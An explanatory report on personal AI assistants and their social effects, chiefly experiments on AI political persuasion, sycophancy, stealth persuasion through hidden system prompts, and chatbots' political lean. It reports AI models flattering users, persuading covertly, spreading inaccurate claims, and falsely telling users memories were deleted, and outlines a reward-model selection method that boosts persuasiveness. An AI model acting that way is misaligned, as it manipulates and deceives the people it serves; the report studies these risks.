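# Early social problems of personal AIs: manipulation, polarisation, insularity, dependency, mobs and crime

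## What a personal AI is and how it can influence its user

A personal AI is an AI assistant or companion that one person uses regularly, that keeps information about them, and that may act for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used, and Meta and Anthropic offer similar assistants. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI, usually called companions, serve mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Each of these products runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a conversation word by word. People ask these systems about work, health, money, politics and their marriages, usually in private, and the answers can change what they believe, buy and do.

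### Four features

A personal AI is an assistant that remembers its user, tailors its answers to them, messages them unprompted, and acts on their behalf. Each of these features gives it a different way to influence the user.

In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen lists several forms of memory: longer context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), stored transcripts and summaries of old chats, single facts extracted from what a user says, and profiles that predict the user's preferences and behaviour. Bogen, who worked on AI policy at Meta, is concerned about one assistant drafting a person's work emails, interpreting their blood tests and planning their budget, since people once took care to keep these matters separate. This mixing is already well under way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), even non-paying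 users in the United States have been able to connect their bank accounts since October. The company also reports that more than 70% of the people who connect health data let ChatGPT use it without asking each time.

An assistant that remembers its user can fit its answers to that person. A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define a personalised model as one that also takes the user into account, so that p(next word | words so far) becomes p(next word | words so far, user). Two people who type the same question can then get different answers, and neither sees the other's. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes an assistant more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review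 of the research, cites some experiments in which fitting the message to the person helped a little and others in which it made little or no difference.

For its first three years, ChatGPT only replied to users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) then presented a daily briefing feature with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Non-paying users can now set up three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day, and some subscribers in the United States get unprompted text messages. When an assistant can write first, its maker's rules can determine when it writes and what it brings up, so it is no longer confined to subjects its user raises.

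The newest feature of personal AIs is that they can act on the user's behalf. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations and can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended them from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots also need the user's approval to make payments. But a user who approves a broadband deal has usually not seen the deals that the assistant passed over, so the assistant can change what people do without changing what they believe.

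ChatGPT with a dot has all four features. Its closest rivals are Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, and Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview since 21 October. Both are also always-on assistants, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Companion apps rely mostly on memory and answers fitted to the user.

### How many people use them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The figure was about 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. Some of the 1.2 billion are probably duplicates. OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number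 of ChatGPT users* (2026). Still, the market research firm Sensor Tower made a similar estimate of a billion monthly users for the app in May, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*.

Far fewer people have an assistant that acts for them around the clock. Dots come only with certain paid plans. Citing a press briefing, Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT has a little over 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts. That is about one in twelve weekly users, and the share with a dot must be smaller because many subscribers will never set one up. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to estimates collected by Bengio and colleagues. At the end of 2026, then, the typical personal AI talks and remembers, and many more people could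 be influenced through conversation than through delegated action.

### Who sets its behaviour, and who pays

How an assistant answers a given person on a given day depends mostly on its post-training, its system prompt and its memory, and different people control each.

After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. This post-training shapes how polite and cautious the model is and how readily it disagrees. The results apply to every user at once. Changing them takes another round of training, and outsiders can only infer what the developer was aiming for.

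The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, either the developer or another company that rents the model, places before each conversation. The user normally does not see it, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. Bogen gives the example of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose system prompt told it to "NEVER confirm to the user" that it had changed or forgotten a memory.

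Users partly control an assistant's memory, since they supply most of it by talking and can in principle delete it, but the company's software selects what to keep and when to retrieve it. When Bogen's team tested the delete controls of several assistants, some memories disappeared on request. In other cases the assistant said it had deleted the information, then revealed under further questioning that it still had it. One reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and could not, so the fault may have been intermittent.

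So the developer or the operator is best placed to steer millions of users in one direction. An outsider can more easily steer a single user, for instance by planting text in a web page that the assistant will read and perhaps store.

The money comes from subscribers, advertisers and employers. Ads appear only on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). An employer that buys ChatGPT for its staff can partly decide what the assistant may do, because workspace administrators control many of the settings. Bogen doubts that even a paid subscription gets someone an assistant that serves only the subscriber's interests. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to make leaving difficult, and an assistant that has accumulated years of personal history is hard to leave.

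### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe manipulation as influence towards a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with "rational persuasion", in which honest argument brings people to a belief that they authentically endorse, and add that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

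Two experiments from their review show why the line matters and is hard to enforce. In one, a model gave people arguments against a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief was still weaker two months later. Bengio and colleagues class this as arguably beneficial. In the other, people wrote about social media with an AI tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions shifted towards that side, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Both systems changed people's opinions, but only the second depended on people failing to notice the influence. Comparing opinions before and after would not reveal that difference.

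Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. It can arise without anyone intending it. In the most common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant until its answers earn high predicted scores. The people choosing often cannot check whether an answer is correct, but they can always tell whether it is pleasant and takes their side. If they choose agreeable answers even slightly more often than those answers deserve, the training makes the assistant more agreeable. Bengio and colleagues warn that such methods "may reward models for manipulating users". Rewarding true answers instead requires someone to define truth, and the same researchers report that it can backfire by teaching the model deceptions that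 are harder to catch.

Unlike an operator campaigning for a cause, who pushes all users in the same direction, a sycophantic assistant pushes each user further in the direction they already lean. The average opinion across a population might therefore not move at all.

### From one conversation to a population

Most evidence on influence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to talk with an AI or do something else, then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the conversation.

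Results are often given in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 25% is 5 pp. The conspiracy conversations lowered belief by 16.5 pp on average, and the slanted writing tool moved opinions by 13 pp. In many of these studies, the percentage is a person's own rating of how much they agree with a statement, so a shift of 13 pp does not mean that 13 out of 100 people changed sides.

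Researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD) when a scale has no natural units, as with loneliness. The SD measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire have an SD of 10 points, a treatment that lowers them by 2 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves someone from the middle to a point where about 58% of people are lonelier.

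An experiment of this kind measures what happens to people whom the researchers have made sure to expose. The effect on a society depends on three further quantities:

effect on a population = people reached × share exposed × effect per exposure × share that lasts

The people reached are everyone who uses the system. The share exposed is the fraction of those users who encounter the influence. The experiments estimate the effect per exposure. The last factor is the fraction of that effect that lasts until it matters, for instance until an election.

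Suppose 20 million people in a country use the same assistant, and its operator has told it to speak well of a planned road toll whenever traffic comes up. In the month before a referendum, traffic comes up for 5% of users, or 1 million people. The assistant raises support for the toll among them by 4 percentage points, or 40,000 people. A quarter of those new supporters still favour the toll on voting day, so the operator gains 10,000 votes in a country where perhaps 15 million people vote. Applying the experiment's 4-point effect to every user, and assuming it didn't fade, would have predicted a gain of 800,000 votes.

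Letting the assistant start conversations about the toll would be a small change. But if it then reached half its users instead of a twentieth, the gain would rise to 100,000 votes, even if the assistant were no more persuasive.

Doubts about AI influence are mostly about whether its messages reach people. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or effective outside the laboratory. One reason they offer is that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. This obstacle is much smaller for the operator of an assistant that people already open every week than for an outsider running fake accounts. Another reason they give, which applies to operators too, is that people who hear competing views may give less weight to any single source.

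Because the formula multiplies averages, it understates the total when the people most exposed are also the most easily influenced. This may be true of lonely people who talk with a companion for hours each day. A tiny average can also hide severe harm to very few people. When someone is exposed to the same influence a hundred times, the third factor has to cover the whole series, because a hundred conversations may not have a hundred times the effect of one.

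The problems to which this accounting applies are these:

- Political manipulation: assistants change what people believe about public affairs or how they vote, openly or by stealth.
- Commercial steering: recommendations and purchases serve a seller or the operator at the user's expense.
- Polarisation: groups of users move apart in their opinions, or come to dislike each other more.
- Distraction and attachment: people give an assistant more time or feeling than they would wish to on reflection.
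- Withdrawal: people see less of each other, or hear fewer views from outside their own circle.
- Loss of skill: people become less able to do things, or to judge them, without help.
- Mobs: assistants help crowds to form, agree on a target and act faster than anyone can calm them.
- Crime: offenders use personal AIs as tools, as a way to reach their users, or as targets.

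## How a persuasive conversation changes political views and actions

Researchers have run a series of large experiments on the simplest case of political influence, in which a model is instructed to persuade a person who has agreed to talk with it. Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants recruited online rate how much they agree with a political statement, such as "illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition". They then exchange typed messages with a model given a system prompt to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has a neutral conversation or none.

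### One conversation about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these projects, three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages to be paid and could continue to ten. They averaged seven rounds, or nine minutes. The conversations moved agreement towards the model's side by 9.4 percentage points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had started out opposed.

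Some participants only read a 200-word message the model had written. Conversation moved people further than reading did, by 2.9 points (41% more) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52% more) with GPT-4.5. Reading alone therefore moved people by about 7 points, which is most of the effect of a conversation. Conversation may have moved people further partly because several rounds of replies contain more argument than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its studies were much smaller.

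### Model size and training

One worry is that models will become steadily more persuasive as they grow. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to train it on text, and found that each tenfold increase was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasiveness. A model a hundred times larger than the largest they tested would therefore gain about 3.2 points. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among the commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be equally large. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

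The researchers then tried to train for persuasion directly. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. On these they trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
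3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message from the participant.
4. The reward model scored every candidate, and the software sent only the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the process began again with the longer conversation.

The software predicts how persuasive each candidate reply would be, given the conversation so far, and sends the one with the highest score. Unlike the post-training that can produce sycophancy, this method predicts changes of opinion rather than approval, and it does not train the persuading model. All the gain comes from selection, so it depends on how much the candidates differ. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is hardly any improvement if the candidates are nearly alike.

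The results fit this account. The reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models but only about 0.6 to that of commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies vary less. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group that lacks access to the best commercial models, or wants to avoid their safeguards, could still build a highly persuasive model. It would first need thousands of recorded conversations and a measure of how much each one changed the person's opinion, and these are harder to obtain than the model.

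### Candidates in real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could change people's opinions of well-known politicians. They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and randomly assigned each participant to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the person. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (fully for one candidate) to 100 (fully for the other).

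| Election | Participants | Distance between the two groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 points |

These distances are between two groups that the models pushed in opposite directions. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved its group by half the distance. The British policy figures instead compare one persuaded group with a control group. American preferences between Harris and Trump therefore shifted much less than British opinions on policy. Vargiu and Nai still consider the American effect larger than that of typical political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

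The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who had talked with the pro-Carney model were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who had talked with the pro-Poilievre model. In the United States, the corresponding difference for Harris was 3.1 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views on it, those who talked to a model arguing for "yes" and those who talked to one arguing for "no" ended up 23 points apart, though this part of the experiment had only 193 participants. The most likely explanation is that few people had heard the arguments before, whereas almost every American had already made up their mind about Trump. If so, a persuasive assistant would have the most influence on people's views of local measures, technical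 policies and little-known candidates.

### Newer models and human rivals

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Several teams have since tested later ones.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) counted how many people supported a policy after a conversation with an AI, so its results are percentage points of people. In August 2025, conversations with four models raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points on average, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The conversations took several times as long as the video, so the results compare the two formats as campaigns would use them, not their effect per minute. In a second experiment that November, covering tuition and the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support the most, by 19 points, followed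 by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 at about 15 and Grok 4 at 12.

As recently as December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found insufficient evidence that models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against people with strong reasons to win. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

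| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

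The newest measurement comes from a test on 1,000 people, run before the longer field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In a single conversation about universal basic income, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. A shift of 0.82 is enough to move someone from the middle of the range to above about 79% of people. But many people have only weak opinions about basic income, so these results alone don't show that the latest models persuade better than those of 2025.

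### Personal details matter less than facts

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, despite the common fear that an AI will persuade by knowing its target. They personalised conversations by telling the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, by training models on conversations that came with the participant's age, education, politics and similar details, and by giving those details to the reward model. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that a model without personalisation was not significantly less persuasive.

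These comparisons tested only a narrow form of personalisation. Even the "non-personalised" model read and responded to what each person typed, and lacked little more than their questionnaire answers. A personal AI may have years of its user's conversations, and neither experiment tested whether that would make it more persuasive.

Facts made a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight instructions, which ranged from storytelling to moral appeals. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners first listen at length to a voter's views, did worse than the bare instruction. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim went with an estimated 0.3 points more opinion change.

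Two experiments tested this by restricting the AI's replies. When Lin and colleagues told the model not to use facts, the gap between the two groups shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its replies from about 294 words to 55. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero.

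Chen and colleagues disagree. When they reused the instruction to supply information, they found no overall gain. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5 moved opinions by 11 points with it and by 20 without it. The researchers then had a model rate thousands of the conversations. The use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, while urging people to do something concrete, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relation. They also object that a model forbidden to use facts may argue worse in general.

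The objection has some merit, and it also applies to the slowed-down AI, because short replies leave out other things as well as facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Chen and colleagues covered only two issues, and the evidence from their strategy ratings is correlational. The number of claims probably matters for most models, but an instruction to supply facts can also make a particular model do less of what it otherwise does well.

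### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of what the models claimed was true. In the 2025 experiments an automated fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of some 467,000 claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
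| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Instruction to supply facts | +2.3 points (all models) | −16 points (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, within chance | +4.9 points |

The combination of settings that persuaded best moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among opponents. Nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

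When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make information up, it made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehood appears to be a by-product of pressing a model for more and more facts, since it runs out of good ones and keeps going. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one).

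The models made more errors when arguing for one political side than for the other. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump model's first messages scored about 35 points lower for accuracy on a 0 to 100 scale than the pro-Harris model's, and the gap narrowed as conversations went on. Because the AI fact-checker that gave these scores could have been biased, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to a group with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the group on average agreed with every one. According to Vargiu and Nai, models arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. They attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge, though the experiments do not establish the cause. An operator who gave the models on both sides the same honest-sounding instruction would still misinform one side's audience more.

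In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model instructed to be truthful still raised belief in conspiracy theories, though by less. It misled people by the way it arranged accurate statements. Sometimes, when told to argue for a conspiracy theory, the model began presenting the facts, ended up arguing against the theory, and left people believing in it less than before. A fact-checker that examines claims one at a time would catch invented statistics but miss a misleading selection of real ones.

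### How much of the change lasts

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. For the United States, Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the shift remained, but this figure is less certain because it comes from comparing each person's change straight after the conversation with their change a month later. When the researchers compared the two groups directly at follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

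The contest with debaters had the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If the change in opinion faded at a constant rate, with 40% surviving each month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The decline therefore seems to be steep at first and then much slower, although the two follow-ups involved different models and issues. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations in the last days before the election. Timing would matter less if an operator could repeat the conversation, but these experiments do not show how much repetition adds.

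### From opinions to actions

People may rate an issue differently after a conversation without being willing to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also get people to act, using real British petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the voting system. Its two experiments involved 14,779 people. The researchers instructed the models to get participants to sign without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, give their full name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

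In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points over a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. The second experiment used some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also different instructions and partly different petitions, so the comparison does not show whether better models caused the larger effect.

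The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers measured how each condition (a given model with a given instruction, for example) affected support for the petition and signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With only 15 and 8 conditions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. The results for the separate strategies are clearer evidence. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to decide when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

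One reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it and needed only a prompt to act. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where the models shifted candidate preferences mainly among opponents and raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss this mobilising effect, which matters most when many people act at once, as in a crowd.

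Donations followed a similar pattern to signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The donations and signatures were small commitments that people could make on the spot, and nobody has shown that a ten-minute chat gets people to spend a day volunteering for a campaign.

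### Suspicion and paid attention

People resist persuasion more when they suspect a motive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before the conversation. It explained that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take did not help noticeably more, and trust in AI in general did not fall significantly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people saw it as partisan.

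Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but it still changed some minds, according to Nature Asia (2025). An assistant that hid its intent to persuade might be more persuasive than those results suggest.

The more serious limit is attention, because these experiments relied on people who were paid to take part. Most British participants in the 2025 experiments continued after two rounds, when they could have left without losing their fee, so the conversations evidently held some interest. But they had already agreed to spend the time on a survey. In the contest with debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that such sustained engagement is easy to reproduce elsewhere. People who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet have not set aside time to discuss housing policy. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet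 5 were very persuasive about basic income in a single paid conversation, but eight weeks of attempts to persuade people during their everyday chats had little effect on their political views.

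## How much political influence everyday use delivers

Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets could still come under political influence in four ways. The assistant's owner could change its instructions. Its answers could lean to one side without anyone intending it. The user could ask it how to vote. Or a political campaign could contact the user with its own bot.

### An owner who changes the instructions

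In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate the fear that a company could use its system prompt or training methods to steer millions of users. Grok's claims were easy to spot because they were so far off topic. A more careful company would wait until the subject came up naturally, and the researchers built an assistant to test how well that works.

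They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. The platform resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and new users could bring along a summary of what their previous assistant knew about them. For four weeks they got used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning trips. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

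- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. (For the few who had no view, chance decided the side.)
- 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

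The assistant had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only if the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

After eight weeks, stealth persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for stealth persuasion (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7).

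### Few exposures, and weak ones

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter at least one mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in the daily digest and suggested conversation topics on the home page. Over the last three weeks the share rose to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken 11 more weeks. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

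If the assistant affected only the 60% of people who saw a mention, the average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues divide by 0.51 instead, which gives 0.068. They use the increase in the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side, which was 51 percentage points, because some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. On either calculation, people who got the message moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

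Low exposure therefore explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of each exposure explains the remaining factor of five. An owner who reached every user with the same kind of passing remark would still move opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

One likely reason is that the stealth conversations said less about basic income, with a median of 54 words each compared with 212 in the open one. Another is that the effect faded, since many people had seen their last mention weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the previous 24 hours, the average effect was 0.099, though these people were not a random sample.

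Repeated persuasion did not appear to have more effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion went on to have an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations over eight weeks, compared with 0.8 for those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. These numbers are too small to show much about the effect of an assistant that returns to a subject every day.

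### What a determined owner could do

Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. Even their restrained assistant aroused some suspicion. The stealth group rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. The open conversation scored 1.55 higher on the same question. However, the stealth group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The researchers were paying for ten conversations a week, so the experiment could not show whether suspicious users would have left.

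It also covered a single issue on a small platform with paid users. Some of these limits probably made persuasion look easier than it is. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, so a hidden campaign on either issue would have had far fewer chances to raise it. Other limits probably made persuasion look harder than it is. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, and they had used the assistant for only a month beforehand. The researchers also changed only the assistant's system prompt, whereas a company could train its model to persuade as well.

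The two added features nearly doubled exposure in three weeks, although the hidden instruction stayed the same. A company with a billion users could do more, because it also controls the daily briefing, the notifications and the suggested questions. By themselves, these channels would only deliver a weak message to more people, but they could also lead people into longer conversations about the chosen subject.

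An earlier test on the same platform suggests how much difference that would make. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, steer web searches towards favourable sources and never disclose its aim. For the other, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and undetectable after nine.

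The researchers regard this test as close to open persuasion because they had directed people to the topic. But the slant was hidden, and an assistant's owner could also suggest a topic openly while hiding which side the assistant takes. The small effect in the main experiment was probably due to the assistant making only passing remarks, and not to secrecy alone. The conclusion that large effects require open persuasion is therefore too strong.

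Their better argument is that outsiders can check for covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what an assistant tells people. Outsiders can regularly ask the assistant the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. Auditors would need to test the product that people actually use, with accounts that resemble those of the users an owner might target. A test from a blank account would not reveal an instruction that applied only to undecided voters in one state.

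A very small effect can matter at scale. If 50 million voters used an assistant with such an instruction, a shift of one percentage point would amount to 500,000 votes. However, the experiment cannot rule out a shift of zero, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement in a prominent election than on basic income. The effect was larger among opponents whom the assistant nudged towards basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than among supporters whom it nudged away (0.022), partly because arguments in favour fitted more easily into ordinary conversation. An owner might therefore find it easier to promote a little-known policy than to attack one.

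### A lean that nobody ordered

Assistants can also favour one side because of the text they learned from or the people who rated their answers. The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 with more than two dozen questions on subjects such as the death penalty and campaign spending, as Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* A reporter classified each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model:

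| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Arya's result is the most surprising, since Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Evidently a model's answers do not reliably reflect its owner's stated politics.

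The test probably exaggerates the lean that users encounter. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view, and Anthropic objected that few people use Claude this way. OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Decoder says that sorting answers into left and right is too simple when one side's position conflicts with scientific consensus. The Post also used the models through the interface for software developers, with its own system prompt, so it tested them without the instructions that companies add in their consumer apps and could have missed a change like the one to Grok in 2025.

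Asked about transgender rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which match Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone deliberately intervened, but one answer is weak evidence of that. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

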